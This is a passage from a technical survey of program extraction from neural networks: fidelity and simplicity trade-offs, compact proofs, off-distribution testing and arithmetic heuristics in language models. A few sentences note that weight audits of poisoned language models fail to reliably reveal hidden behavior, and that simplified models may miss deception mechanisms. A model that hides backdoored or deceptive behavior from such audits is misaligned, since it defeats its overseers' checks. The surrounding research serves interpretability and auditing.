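Increasing λ makes the programs shorter but less faithful, so repeating the procedure with different values traces the frontier of match accuracy against number of lines. The procedure prunes connections between whole components first, then individual paths, then the pairs of variables in select lines, so that it never has to write out millions of lines. The tuned constants can make up for some of what pruning removes, so the resulting program is partly a fitted model, not just the network with parts removed.

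Finally, the procedure tries to replace each remaining learned matrix or function with a primitive from a library that Huang and colleagues wrote by hand. For example, one primitive makes each position attend to positions that hold the same token. The procedure keeps a replacement only if match accuracy remains high enough.

For finding the most frequent character in a string, the 16,201,616 lines shrank to three. The short program averages the token variable over all positions, which gives the frequency of each character. It uses these frequencies as scores and picks the character with the highest score. The exact translation of a one-layer network for the same task had 56 lines and shrank to an equivalent three-line program.

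Huang and colleagues used common sense to set their threshold for success at a 90% match, and they report the shortest program that passes. Across the successful cases, match accuracy averaged 93% after the first round of pruning and 95% at the end, so the later simplifications did not reduce average fidelity.

Successful extraction mostly went together with length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested them on up to 150. All eight algorithmic tasks on which some network generalized yielded programs, as did 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested parentheses) on which networks generalized. In the main experiments, no network that failed to generalize yielded a program, perhaps because such networks rely on heuristics.

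The link between generalizing and yielding a program isn't perfect. When Huang and colleagues retrained networks from ten random starting points per task, at least three networks yielded programs without generalizing, and at least three generalized without yielding programs. Extraction failed for five formal languages, each time because no linear operation could replace the network's layer normalization. One of the five was the language of parentheses nested up to three levels deep, although the method succeeded for depths of 2, 4 and 12. A short program for depth 3 exists, so a failed extraction doesn't show that a task is complicated. It may reflect how one network learned the task, or a limit of the method.

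The length of the shortest faithful program also depends on which inputs it has to cover. Huang and colleagues took six networks that performed almost perfectly on inputs of up to 50 tokens but badly on longer ones, and required the extracted programs to match the networks only on the shorter inputs. Three of the six could then be decompiled, but the other three still could not, even though they gave the right answers on those inputs.

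The line counts leave out much of the programs' complexity. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of element-wise functions. The remaining operations and functions still contain learned matrices or functions. The sorting program, for example, begins with a select operation whose matrix has a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or at least 22,500 entries. One program for copying strings has a variable with a slot for every possible sequence of three tokens.

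Such a matrix is easier to read than raw weights because each row and column stands for a known token. A heat map of the sorting matrix shows that each number attends most to numbers slightly larger than itself, so a person can summarize the line as "find the next larger number". But match accuracy was measured for the program with the full matrix, and the summary could be less faithful.

Repeated runs tend to agree. For 10 of 21 networks, every pruning run that reached 90% produced the same program. Ten networks trained from different starting points to find the most frequent character all produced the same program, even though pruning left them with seven different patterns of connections.

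### Length of proof

Another way to measure simplicity is by how much computation it takes to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reason that people who understand a network should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, or a stronger conclusion from a proof of the same length. This measure also counts learned matrices, since any calculation that uses one adds to the proof's length.

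"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy, not on its agreement with an extracted program. The two are the same on its test task, returning the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, because the one-line program "return the largest number" is always correct. Most tasks have no such program, so a proof that a network is 95% accurate doesn't show what the network does on the other 5%. The general theorem allows any scoring rule, so in principle it could also be applied to agreement with a program.

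Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers on the task, each with one layer and a single attention head. The networks share a simple method. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

The brute-force proof ignores this and runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The "cubic" proof makes use of the network's structure. It relies on a theorem that if such a network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers in each, then it is also right on the more varied lists related to them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of 64 instead of the fourth power. The "sub-cubic" proofs go further and use the explanation itself, for example by treating attention as depending only on the size of the number attended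 to. These are the average results:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without a refinement | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

Every row uses the same networks, whose true average accuracy is 0.9992. Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by under five percentage points. Cutting computation by a further factor of 16 lowers it by another 25 points.

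The last two rows differ because of an algebraic step. Suppose a proof requires the minimum of a sum whose two parts depend on the same number. Minimizing each part separately is quick, but it can use 3 for that number in one part and 60 in the other. Shifting an average from one part to the other before minimizing removes most of this error. This doubles the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation, so a weak bound can result from a crude proof as well as from a poor explanation.

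### Structureless noise

The part of the network that the explanation leaves out ruins the shortest proofs. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so that part hardly matters in practice. But a proof that doesn't calculate the part's effect has to allow for the worst effect it could have.

Suppose 100 errors of size 0.01 are added to one number. If each is equally likely to be positive or negative, most of them cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 1. An investigator who knows only the sizes of the errors can't rule out the second case.

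The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices. In the product, the pattern "attend more to larger numbers" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. The remainder looks like random noise, and Gross and colleagues call this kind of remainder structureless because they know of no pattern in it that a proof could use. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors mostly cancel, but the short proof was meant to avoid that computation.

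They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why the errors cancel. If so, a good explanation could have high fidelity in every test and still not support a short proof. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of what typically happens.

Deeper networks make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how a proof could follow errors through many layers. If a layer can stretch a difference in its input by up to a factor c, then

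error after this layer ≤ c × error before it + new error.

With c = 3 and a new error of 0.01 in each layer, the bound after ten layers is about 295, which is far too large to be useful.

The same work describes an attempt to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that describes all layers of a model at once. On small language models that write children's stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for individual layers but none for a whole model. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same unit. Penalizing this during training made the dictionary simpler. In one layer, with a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full dictionary, compared with 10% for an ordinary dictionary. With a penalty five times as large, the full dictionary lost half its fidelity in that layer.

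On small tasks, proof length has already helped researchers choose between explanations. The two teams that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as explaining the same model in incompatible ways had studied group operations, a type of abstract multiplication. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned the earlier explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new explanation gave tighter bounds with less computation.

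*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification software to find circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. It also proves that the circuits are minimal in various senses. The guarantee of agreement concerns fidelity, unlike a bound on accuracy, but a circuit is still a piece of the network and not a readable program.

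### Must a simpler program differ from its network?

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a network's function f is the length of the shortest program that gives the network's answer on every input. Rao proves that if an extracted program g has a complexity lower than K(f) by more than a small constant, g and f must differ on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

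The theorem compares the program with the shortest exact description of what the network does, which may be far shorter than the weights. The histogram network that Lee and colleagues checked on all 335,922 short lists was wrong on 42 of them. An exact description for these inputs needs only a correct counting program and a list of the exceptions. Identifying each exception takes 19 bits and recording the wrong answer takes at most 19 more, so the exceptions add about 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. The resulting program is still very short and matches the network on all of these inputs. Removing the exceptions makes it shorter, but it then differs from the network on exactly those 42 inputs.

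So replacing a large set of weights with a short program needn't reduce fidelity. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of explanation partly on this possibility. It treats the search for an explanation as an optimization problem with separate measures of faithfulness and complexity, and describes ways to restructure a model into simpler parts without changing its function. The loss that Rao's theorem describes begins only when this kind of compression can go no further.

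Nobody can tell in general where that point is, because no procedure can compute K(f) for every function. Finding an exact program shows that K(f) is at most that program's length, but failing to find one doesn't show that K(f) is large. K(f) also depends on the programming language, by up to a constant that is negligible for long programs but not for short ones. For example, sorting takes one line in a language with a sort command and several in one without. The shortest program may also be unreadable, like a compressed file.

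K(f) is probably large for large language models. A model that has memorized a million unrelated facts, each containing 10 bits of information, has no exact description much shorter than 10 million bits. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, given the variety of its training data, though they think one might express individual skills. Rao goes further and argues that no regulation can simultaneously secure unrestricted AI capabilities, negligible error, and explanations that people can understand. Rao's conclusion depends on how much error counts as negligible, and on which inputs, even if the shortest exact description of a capable model is too long to read.

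The theorem guarantees only one disagreement. Rao also gives a stronger result for random functions, which assign each input a yes or no by coin toss, but it can't be right as stated. Rao claims that any program even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. With 20 yes-or-no features, however, the table has 1,048,576 rows, and a program that stores the first million is wrong on fewer than 5% of them. The counting argument in Rao's proof works only for programs up to about 18% of the table's length. Even for a function with no pattern, fidelity declines gradually as the program gets shorter.

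Rao also extends the one-disagreement result to average error, claiming that any program simpler than the network must have an average error above zero. This claim fails when some inputs never occur. If the three smoke detectors never all go off together, then "alarm if A has gone off" matches the badly trained network on every reading that occurs, although it is simpler than the network's full function. A program too short to describe a network exactly can still have perfect fidelity on distribution if it disagrees with the network only off distribution.

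## Fidelity outside the distribution the program was fitted to

Suppose a network outputs yes or no for inputs made of 20 yes-or-no features, which makes 1,048,576 possible inputs. An investigator compares an extracted program with the network on a million of them and finds no disagreements. That leaves 48,576 inputs untested, so 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ different functions agree with the network on all the tested inputs. The program is one of these functions, but it may differ from the network on the untested inputs.

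*The Heuristic Core* (2024) describes a similar effect within a single language model. Some of the model's subnetworks all closely match its performance on familiar test data but vary widely on harder inputs of a different kind. Any of them could pass for a faithful simplification if tested only on the familiar data.

How far a test result carries over depends on how much the two distributions overlap. If no input is more than c times as common in the new distribution as in the old one, then

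disagreement on the new distribution ≤ c × disagreement on the old one.

After 2,000 tests with no disagreements, the 3/n limit on the disagreement rate is 0.15%. If a new use makes some inputs 100 times as common, that limit rises to 15%. If the new use includes inputs that never occurred before, the old tests set no limit.

### Rare, shifted, impossible and adversarial inputs

"Off distribution" covers several situations that need different tests. The badly trained smoke alarm can illustrate them. The program "alarm if A has gone off" disagrees with that network only when all three detectors go off and the network stays silent.

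If smoke reaches all three detectors in one reading out of 1,000, that input is rare but still on distribution, and a large enough random sample will include it. Moving the system to an open-plan building, where smoke reaches all three detectors in one reading out of ten, shifts the distribution. Fidelity drops from 99.9% to 90%, although neither the network nor the program has changed, and only a sample from the new building would reveal the drop.

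An impossible input is one that the system's surroundings can't produce, such as a reading of 0.5 from a detector that reports only 0 or 1. The network still computes an output for it, and the extracted program may give a different one. This disagreement is harmless as long as the input remains impossible, but a wiring fault or a new model of detector could make it possible.

Finally, an arsonist who knows about the flaw can set off all three detectors. An adversary chooses inputs deliberately, so it doesn't matter how often an input occurs in ordinary use, and one disagreement may be enough to do harm. Random sampling is therefore a poor test here.

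*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how much error adversarial inputs can cause in simplified replacements for parts of GPT-2. Some replacements are sparse autoencoders, and others are transcoders, which have to reproduce the computation of part of a layer. For each replacement, a verifier calculates an upper limit on this error, and actual attacks give a lower limit. In layer 1, the verifier proved that the autoencoder's largest error in any one number stays below 1 on average, about as much as adversarial inputs disturb GPT-2's own activations. Both limits rise in later layers, so the increase isn't just due to the verifier overestimating the error. Transcoders generally have larger errors.

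### Brackets and code

Even without an adversary, a simplification can fail on inputs that the network handles well. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), using small transformers whose training data they controlled. One task used strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The network had to predict closing brackets whose partners were at least ten positions back.

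Two-layer networks were trained on 200,000 strings of brackets and tested on several sets of 20,000 strings each. One test set reused patterns of opening and closing from the training data but changed the types of bracket. Others had new patterns or deeper nesting. The networks were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

In these networks, the first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention head in the second layer. An attention head gives each position a "query" and a "key", both lists of numbers, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the current query. They tried three simplifications:

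- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions that capture most of the variation in the keys and queries.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each with the center of its group.
- One-hot attention puts all of the head's attention on the best match, where the original head spreads some over other positions.

The directions and clusters came from 1,000 training strings, while one-hot attention needs no data.

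When reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, as did those of a network simplified by clustering. Someone studying either simplification would have underestimated how well the original network handled new patterns. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network failed on many strings nested 11 or 12 levels deep that the original got right.

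One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It was faithful on both familiar and new patterns but did slightly better than the network on deeper nesting, so passing one off-distribution test doesn't guarantee that a simplification will pass another. At these depths, the original head often gives the correct bracket the most attention, but it gives other brackets enough to make the answer wrong. One-hot attention ignores those other brackets, so it can't explain the network's mistakes.

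The simplified keys and queries seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. On familiar strings the coarse information is usually enough. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the clusters or directions to more varied data might narrow the gap. But even in varied data, a feature that matters for unfamiliar inputs may account for little of the variation, so dimensionality reduction would still discard it.

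Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. The networks had four layers with four attention heads each and were trained on Java functions with up to three levels of brackets. The researchers reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and counted how often the network still predicted the characters it had originally predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

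The gap was largest when the next character belonged to a name used earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which appears to copy earlier text, to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on these characters to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby characters.

The experiments tested simplified networks rather than readable programs, and each changed only one component. The result is still relevant to program extraction because methods such as MIPS also cluster a network's internal states before generating code. Simplifying a whole network at once could produce larger gaps, though the percentages may not carry over to large language models.

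Later work on other kinds of explanation supports the same conclusion. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes a circuit found on one variant of a task, tests it on a second variant, and compares it with a circuit found directly on the second. To separate real failures from chance, it estimates how much scores vary when the same 200 test prompts are resampled. Transfer may succeed in both directions, one or neither, so success from the first variant to the second doesn't establish success in reverse.

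*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses classifiers that predict properties from a sparse autoencoder's features and fail when the distribution shifts. It attributes the failure to training data that doesn't determine which features should generalize, rather than to sparse autoencoders as such. That defense is fair, but the user still has an explanation that fails on new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that finding no mechanism for deception in a simplified model doesn't show that the original has none.

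### Different force laws from one model of orbits

Sometimes the readable formula itself changes with the sample. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect score). They wanted to know whether it had picked up Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to

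m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

They trained the model further to output the size of the force on each planet. Then they gave its answers to PySR, the formula-searching tool that Zhang and colleagues used on the Discrete Transformer. On five samples of solar systems, PySR returned five different laws, all nonsensical. One was proportional to

cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

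which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they ran the same procedure on a model that had direct access to the true masses, velocities and positions. PySR then recovered Newton's law from every sample.

An investigator with only one sample would have had a compact formula and no sign that a second sample would give a different one. But the five formulas don't show that the network contains five programs. The extra training changed the network, so the experiment shows how it adapts to a new task rather than how it originally predicted orbits. The force predictions were also poor, and a formula search returns its best candidate even when no simple formula fits well.

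Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. A model can confuse two such boards and still predict legal moves correctly, but the difference may matter for a new task, such as deciding which player has more pieces.

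*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that transformers can learn a Newtonian model based on forces once three missing assumptions are built in: nearby positions should have similar representations, those representations should be stable, and the next position should depend mainly on the recent past. Models that saw only a short stretch of each orbit learned forces, while models that saw a long stretch learned the orbit's overall geometry, as the astronomer Kepler had.

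Earlier, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) recovered Newton's formula from a network trained on the observed motions of the Sun, planets and moons. That network had Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry built in. Networks can therefore predict orbits almost perfectly with quite different internal models, and the data alone didn't determine which one a network learned.

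### When the program acts

Researchers call a program that plays a game or steers a vehicle a policy. Bewley pointed out that the moves of a policy extracted from a network can lead it into situations the network never encountered. Nobody has tested the policy in those situations, and it is more likely to disagree with the network again there.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, and here the network is the expert. Suppose the program disagrees with the network on a share ε of the situations that the network meets, and each run lasts T steps. The chance of any disagreement before the program leaves the network's path is at most Tε. If the worst possible result is to get all T steps wrong, then

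expected number of mistakes ≤ T × Tε = T²ε.

A program whose inputs don't depend on its actions makes an expected Tε mistakes over T steps, where ε is the error rate per step. In one theoretical example, each output depends on the previous one, so an early mistake leads to errors in later outputs. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this example's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes per run, compared with Tε = 0.1.

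The extra loss grows more slowly when mistakes are easy to undo. Let u be the most loss that one wrong action can add if the network takes over immediately afterwards. If ε now measures disagreement in the situations that the program itself reaches, the extra loss is at most uTε. In a game, u is small if a player can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one wrong step ends the game.

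To reduce disagreement in those situations, Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, an algorithm that runs the learned policy, records the situations the policy reaches, collects the expert's action for each, adds these to the training data and trains again. They tried it on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A policy trained to copy a human driver's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off.

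A policy trained to imitate an expert Super Mario Bros. player had a similar problem. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the policy had no examples of what to do when standing right against one, and it often got stuck there. DAgger collected those situations, and the policy learned to get out of them.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to extract decision trees from game-playing networks. Their method, VIPER, also takes into account that some disagreements matter more than others. It gives each situation s the weight

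value of playing well from s − value after the worst action in s,

and the tree learner sees heavily weighted situations more often. Where every action leads to much the same result, the weight is close to zero.

They use the example of a player in a corridor to show why match accuracy alone can mislead. The largest prize is behind a door near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The network walks left and turns at the door. The program "always go left" agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, and wins nothing. The program "always go right" disagrees at almost every step, but wins the smaller prize. "Always go left" has much higher match accuracy and better describes the network's route, but it is a worse substitute for the network.

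The weighting made the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger with all disagreements weighted equally needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simpler version of Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball in play. The network and the tree both had perfect scores in their test games. A solver then found a way for the tree to lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake.

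Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the fault. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses from the permitted starting positions. The proof is useful to anyone who wants to replace the network with the tree, but it doesn't apply to the network itself. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network may have other undiscovered faults.

### Searching for counterexamples

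The solver was searching for a failure, so it found in seconds what the test games had missed. Investigators can likewise search for inputs on which a program and its network disagree. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) made this search part of the extraction process for recurrent networks that accept or reject strings.

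Weiss and colleagues used L*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which running the network on the string answers directly. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, which string it gets wrong. Nobody knows an efficient way to answer the second for networks in general, so they approximated the answer with a rough map of the network's hidden states.

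The map starts as a single region, and the method explores it alongside the proposed automaton. When the two conflict on a string, the method runs the network on that string. If the automaton is wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample and revises the automaton. If the map is wrong, the method splits one of the map's regions. Every counterexample is therefore a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. Extraction ends when the automaton and the map agree, although both could still be wrong about the same string.

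Weiss and colleagues compared this with random testing on two networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses among lowercase letters. Each extraction had 400 seconds:

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Match with network on training strings | Deepest nesting handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Guided search | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Guided search | 99.98% | 8 |
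| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

GRU and LSTM are two designs of recurrent network. Random testing did badly because deeply nested strings rarely occur by chance. With 28 symbols, the chance that a random string of length 20 is ten opening parentheses followed by ten closing ones is about 1 in 10²⁹. The guided search found counterexamples at successive nesting depths within seconds of each other. It also found an unbalanced string that the GRU network wrongly accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on its roughly 44,600 training strings.

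Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon showed that it accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which has an @ sign. Random testing for 400 seconds found no counterexamples except the sample address Weiss and colleagues had supplied.

But finding these errors didn't produce a good program. After about three minutes, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings, and it ran out of time during the next revision. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned. The search was still useful as an audit, because it found errors in a network that had a perfect test score.

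### Exact programs for Breakout

The Breakout programs that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 extracted in November 2026 are the strongest evidence so far that extracted programs can stay faithful off distribution. They matched Astra's network in all 49,189 states tested and averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, which Goworek and colleagues found was exactly the network's score. Errors here can compound only after a program first disagrees with the network, and no disagreement occurred in the tests.

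The same two language models decompiled networks written by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5, and the programs again matched the networks in every tested state. These networks played much worse, scoring 336, 14 and 1, and the programs reproduced their flaws.

The decision-making units in Astra's network have weights between 200 and 1,000, so they are always fully on or fully off, even for boards that can't occur in play. The corresponding weights in Opus 5.5's network have magnitudes of about 3, and that network can be translated exactly into rules only for boards that can occur.

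For example, suppose a unit adds 3 for every ball on the left half of the board. A real game has one ball, so the sum is either 0 or 3, and the rule "if the ball is on the left, output 3" is exact. On an impossible board with two balls on the left, the sum is 6, but the rule still gives 3. If the unit instead output 1 for any positive sum, the second ball would make no difference.

Fidelity on unfamiliar boards doesn't imply good play on them. Astra's standard network averaged 0.5 and 0.0 points on mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, so a faithful program has to score just as badly on them.

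The limit of about 1 in 16,000 on the disagreement rate assumes independent states, and Goworek and colleagues don't explain how they sampled theirs. If a sample of n states contains m from each game, and ρ measures how strongly results within a game are correlated, a rough correction is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If, for illustration, each game supplied 500 states with a correlation of 0.1, the 49,189 states would be worth about 970 independent ones, and the limit would be about 1 in 320. With one state from each game, no correction would be needed.

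The more important limitation is that language models wrote these networks. Exact translation was possible because the units behave as clean switches, and there is little reason to expect such units in a trained network, where nearly all the weights are nonzero and most are small. The same institute's audits of poisoned language models also found that reading a network's weights does not reliably expose hidden behavior.

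### What a test suite should contain

A single match accuracy can't cover all of these cases. A useful test suite would include:

- Independent draws from the distribution in which people will use the program, such as one state per game.
- Extra examples of rare cases, including inputs that the network gets wrong, where Lal and Mithal's pruned rules were least faithful.
- A separate set for each foreseeable change, such as longer inputs, deeper nesting or an unfamiliar programming language.
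- For policies, complete runs controlled by the program as well as runs controlled by the network, with the cost of each disagreement.
- A guided search for counterexamples, with a statement of how long it ran.
- Impossible inputs, if a fault or an attacker could make them possible.

The scores should stay separate, because good results on many easy inputs can hide failures on a few hard ones. Anyone who uses a counterexample to repair the program needs fresh inputs for the next test. If the developers retrain the network, they should repeat the whole suite of tests. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that a different random start or slightly different data can change how a network generalizes.

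Checking every input would make most of this unnecessary, but it is practical only for small domains. Lee and colleagues could do it for short lists of six symbols. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ inputs, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token prompts.

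A solver can sometimes avoid trying every input, but no known method is fast in every case. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking whether extracted rules hold for a network is co-NP-complete, even for networks built from the simplest common units. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs 1 if its inputs satisfy the formula and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds only if the formula has no solution. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve a large class of logic problems quickly, and nobody has found such a method.

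This is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be much easier to check. Breakout's 600 inputs, each 0 or 1, allow about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, but Astra's network ignores the bricks. If it uses only the positions of the ball, the ball's trail and the paddle, then inputs containing one of each give at most 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 combinations, and a computer can check them all.

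## Whether networks are short programs or collections of heuristics

How much a short program leaves out depends on what the network has learned. It may have learned one compact method, a compact method with many exceptions, or just a set of heuristics, which are narrow rules that each help on only some inputs.

A network that is a short program would have a different fidelity-simplicity frontier from one that is a collection of heuristics. Suppose three networks each accept a million equally common inputs, and simplicity is measured in lines of code. The first network follows a method that takes ten lines to describe, except on 2% of inputs. These exceptions have no pattern, so each takes another line to record. For the second network, ten lines cover 80% of inputs. The exceptions follow rules of their own, a few common and most rare, and each tenfold increase in length covers another five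 percentage points. The third network has 10,000 one-line heuristics, each of which alone decides the answer on its own 100 inputs.

| Lines allowed | Algorithm plus noise | Algorithm plus exceptions | Heuristics throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 85% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 95% | 100% |

The first frontier has a sharp bend, and there is little point in going past it. The second bends and then has a slow tail. The third slopes steadily, with no natural place to stop. Real frontiers are harder to tell apart, because heuristics that differ greatly in how often they apply also produce a curve that flattens. Several heuristics may also apply to the same input and jointly determine the answer, in which case a program containing half of them might match the network on very few inputs.

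Small transformers trained on a single algorithmic task can often be described as short programs. Examples include Huang and colleagues' three-line program for finding the most frequent character and Gross and colleagues' network that picks the largest number, which has "structureless" noise left over. But researchers chose these tasks because they have short solutions, and a small network trained on one task doesn't always find one. A network trained to predict legal Othello moves reportedly uses many separate heuristics. A language model has to learn thousands of tasks at once from text, and the best-studied of these is arithmetic.

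### Arithmetic in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models add and multiply with a general method, like those children learn, or recall memorized answers. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

They first located the components that matter. They ran the model on one prompt while replacing a component's output with its output on another, such as "21 + 17 =". If the first prompt's answer, 158, became less likely and the second's, 38, became more likely, the component was important. A few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where layers in the second half of the model build up the answer. Replacing everything outside this circuit with average values kept 96% of the model's performance, on a scale where 0% means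 averaging every component.

That score measures how strongly the model favors the correct answer on prompts it gets right, so it doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of each of these neurons for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots had recognizable patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders after division, to digit patterns such as "1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place", or to two equal numbers.

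To label the neurons systematically, they took each neuron and each candidate heuristic and compared the k prompts that fit the heuristic with the k prompts that activate the neuron most. The neuron got the label if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. For neurons that promote answers directly, the second list also accounted for how much the neuron raises the correct answer's score. This labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, some with several labels. The threshold is fairly loose, since up to 40% of the prompts that activate a neuron most may not fit its label.

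A few heuristics together can identify an answer that none of them could identify alone. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those of results ending in 8, and a third raises those of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 meet the first two conditions, and of these only 158 meets the third. In the model, many such neurons each raise the right answer's score a little.

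Ablation supported this account. Switching off all the neurons with a given label reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the label, and by less on other prompts. Other heuristics still favored the right answer, which kept accuracy from falling to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose labels fit the particular prompt reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training examined. The heuristics had therefore not replaced an earlier method, at least since the model became good at arithmetic.

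The model's mistakes are harder to infer from the neurons' labels. On average, prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. To reproduce the mistakes, a program would need the strength of each heuristic and the cases where a neuron fails to respond as its label predicts, as well as the heuristics themselves. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations remove neurons rather than replace them with code, so they don't show how closely a program built from the labels would match the model.

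### A more orderly account of addition

Later work found more structure than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three models of similar size. They found that the models represent a number a with a straight line and four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

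Each circle works like a clock face with T positions. When T is 10, moving 5 positions forward from 7 leads to 2, the last digit of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by combining such rotations, a method other researchers had already found in one-layer transformers trained on clock-style addition.

They also tried replacing neurons with formulas, which is closer to extracting a program. In the model GPT-J, they took the most important 1% of neurons (4,587), replaced each one's input with a fitted sum of waves, and held all other neurons at their averages. Accuracy was about 75% of what the same neurons achieve with their real inputs. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, so the full set has about 124,000. The idea can be explained in a sentence, but this version is a long program and still loses about a quarter of the accuracy.

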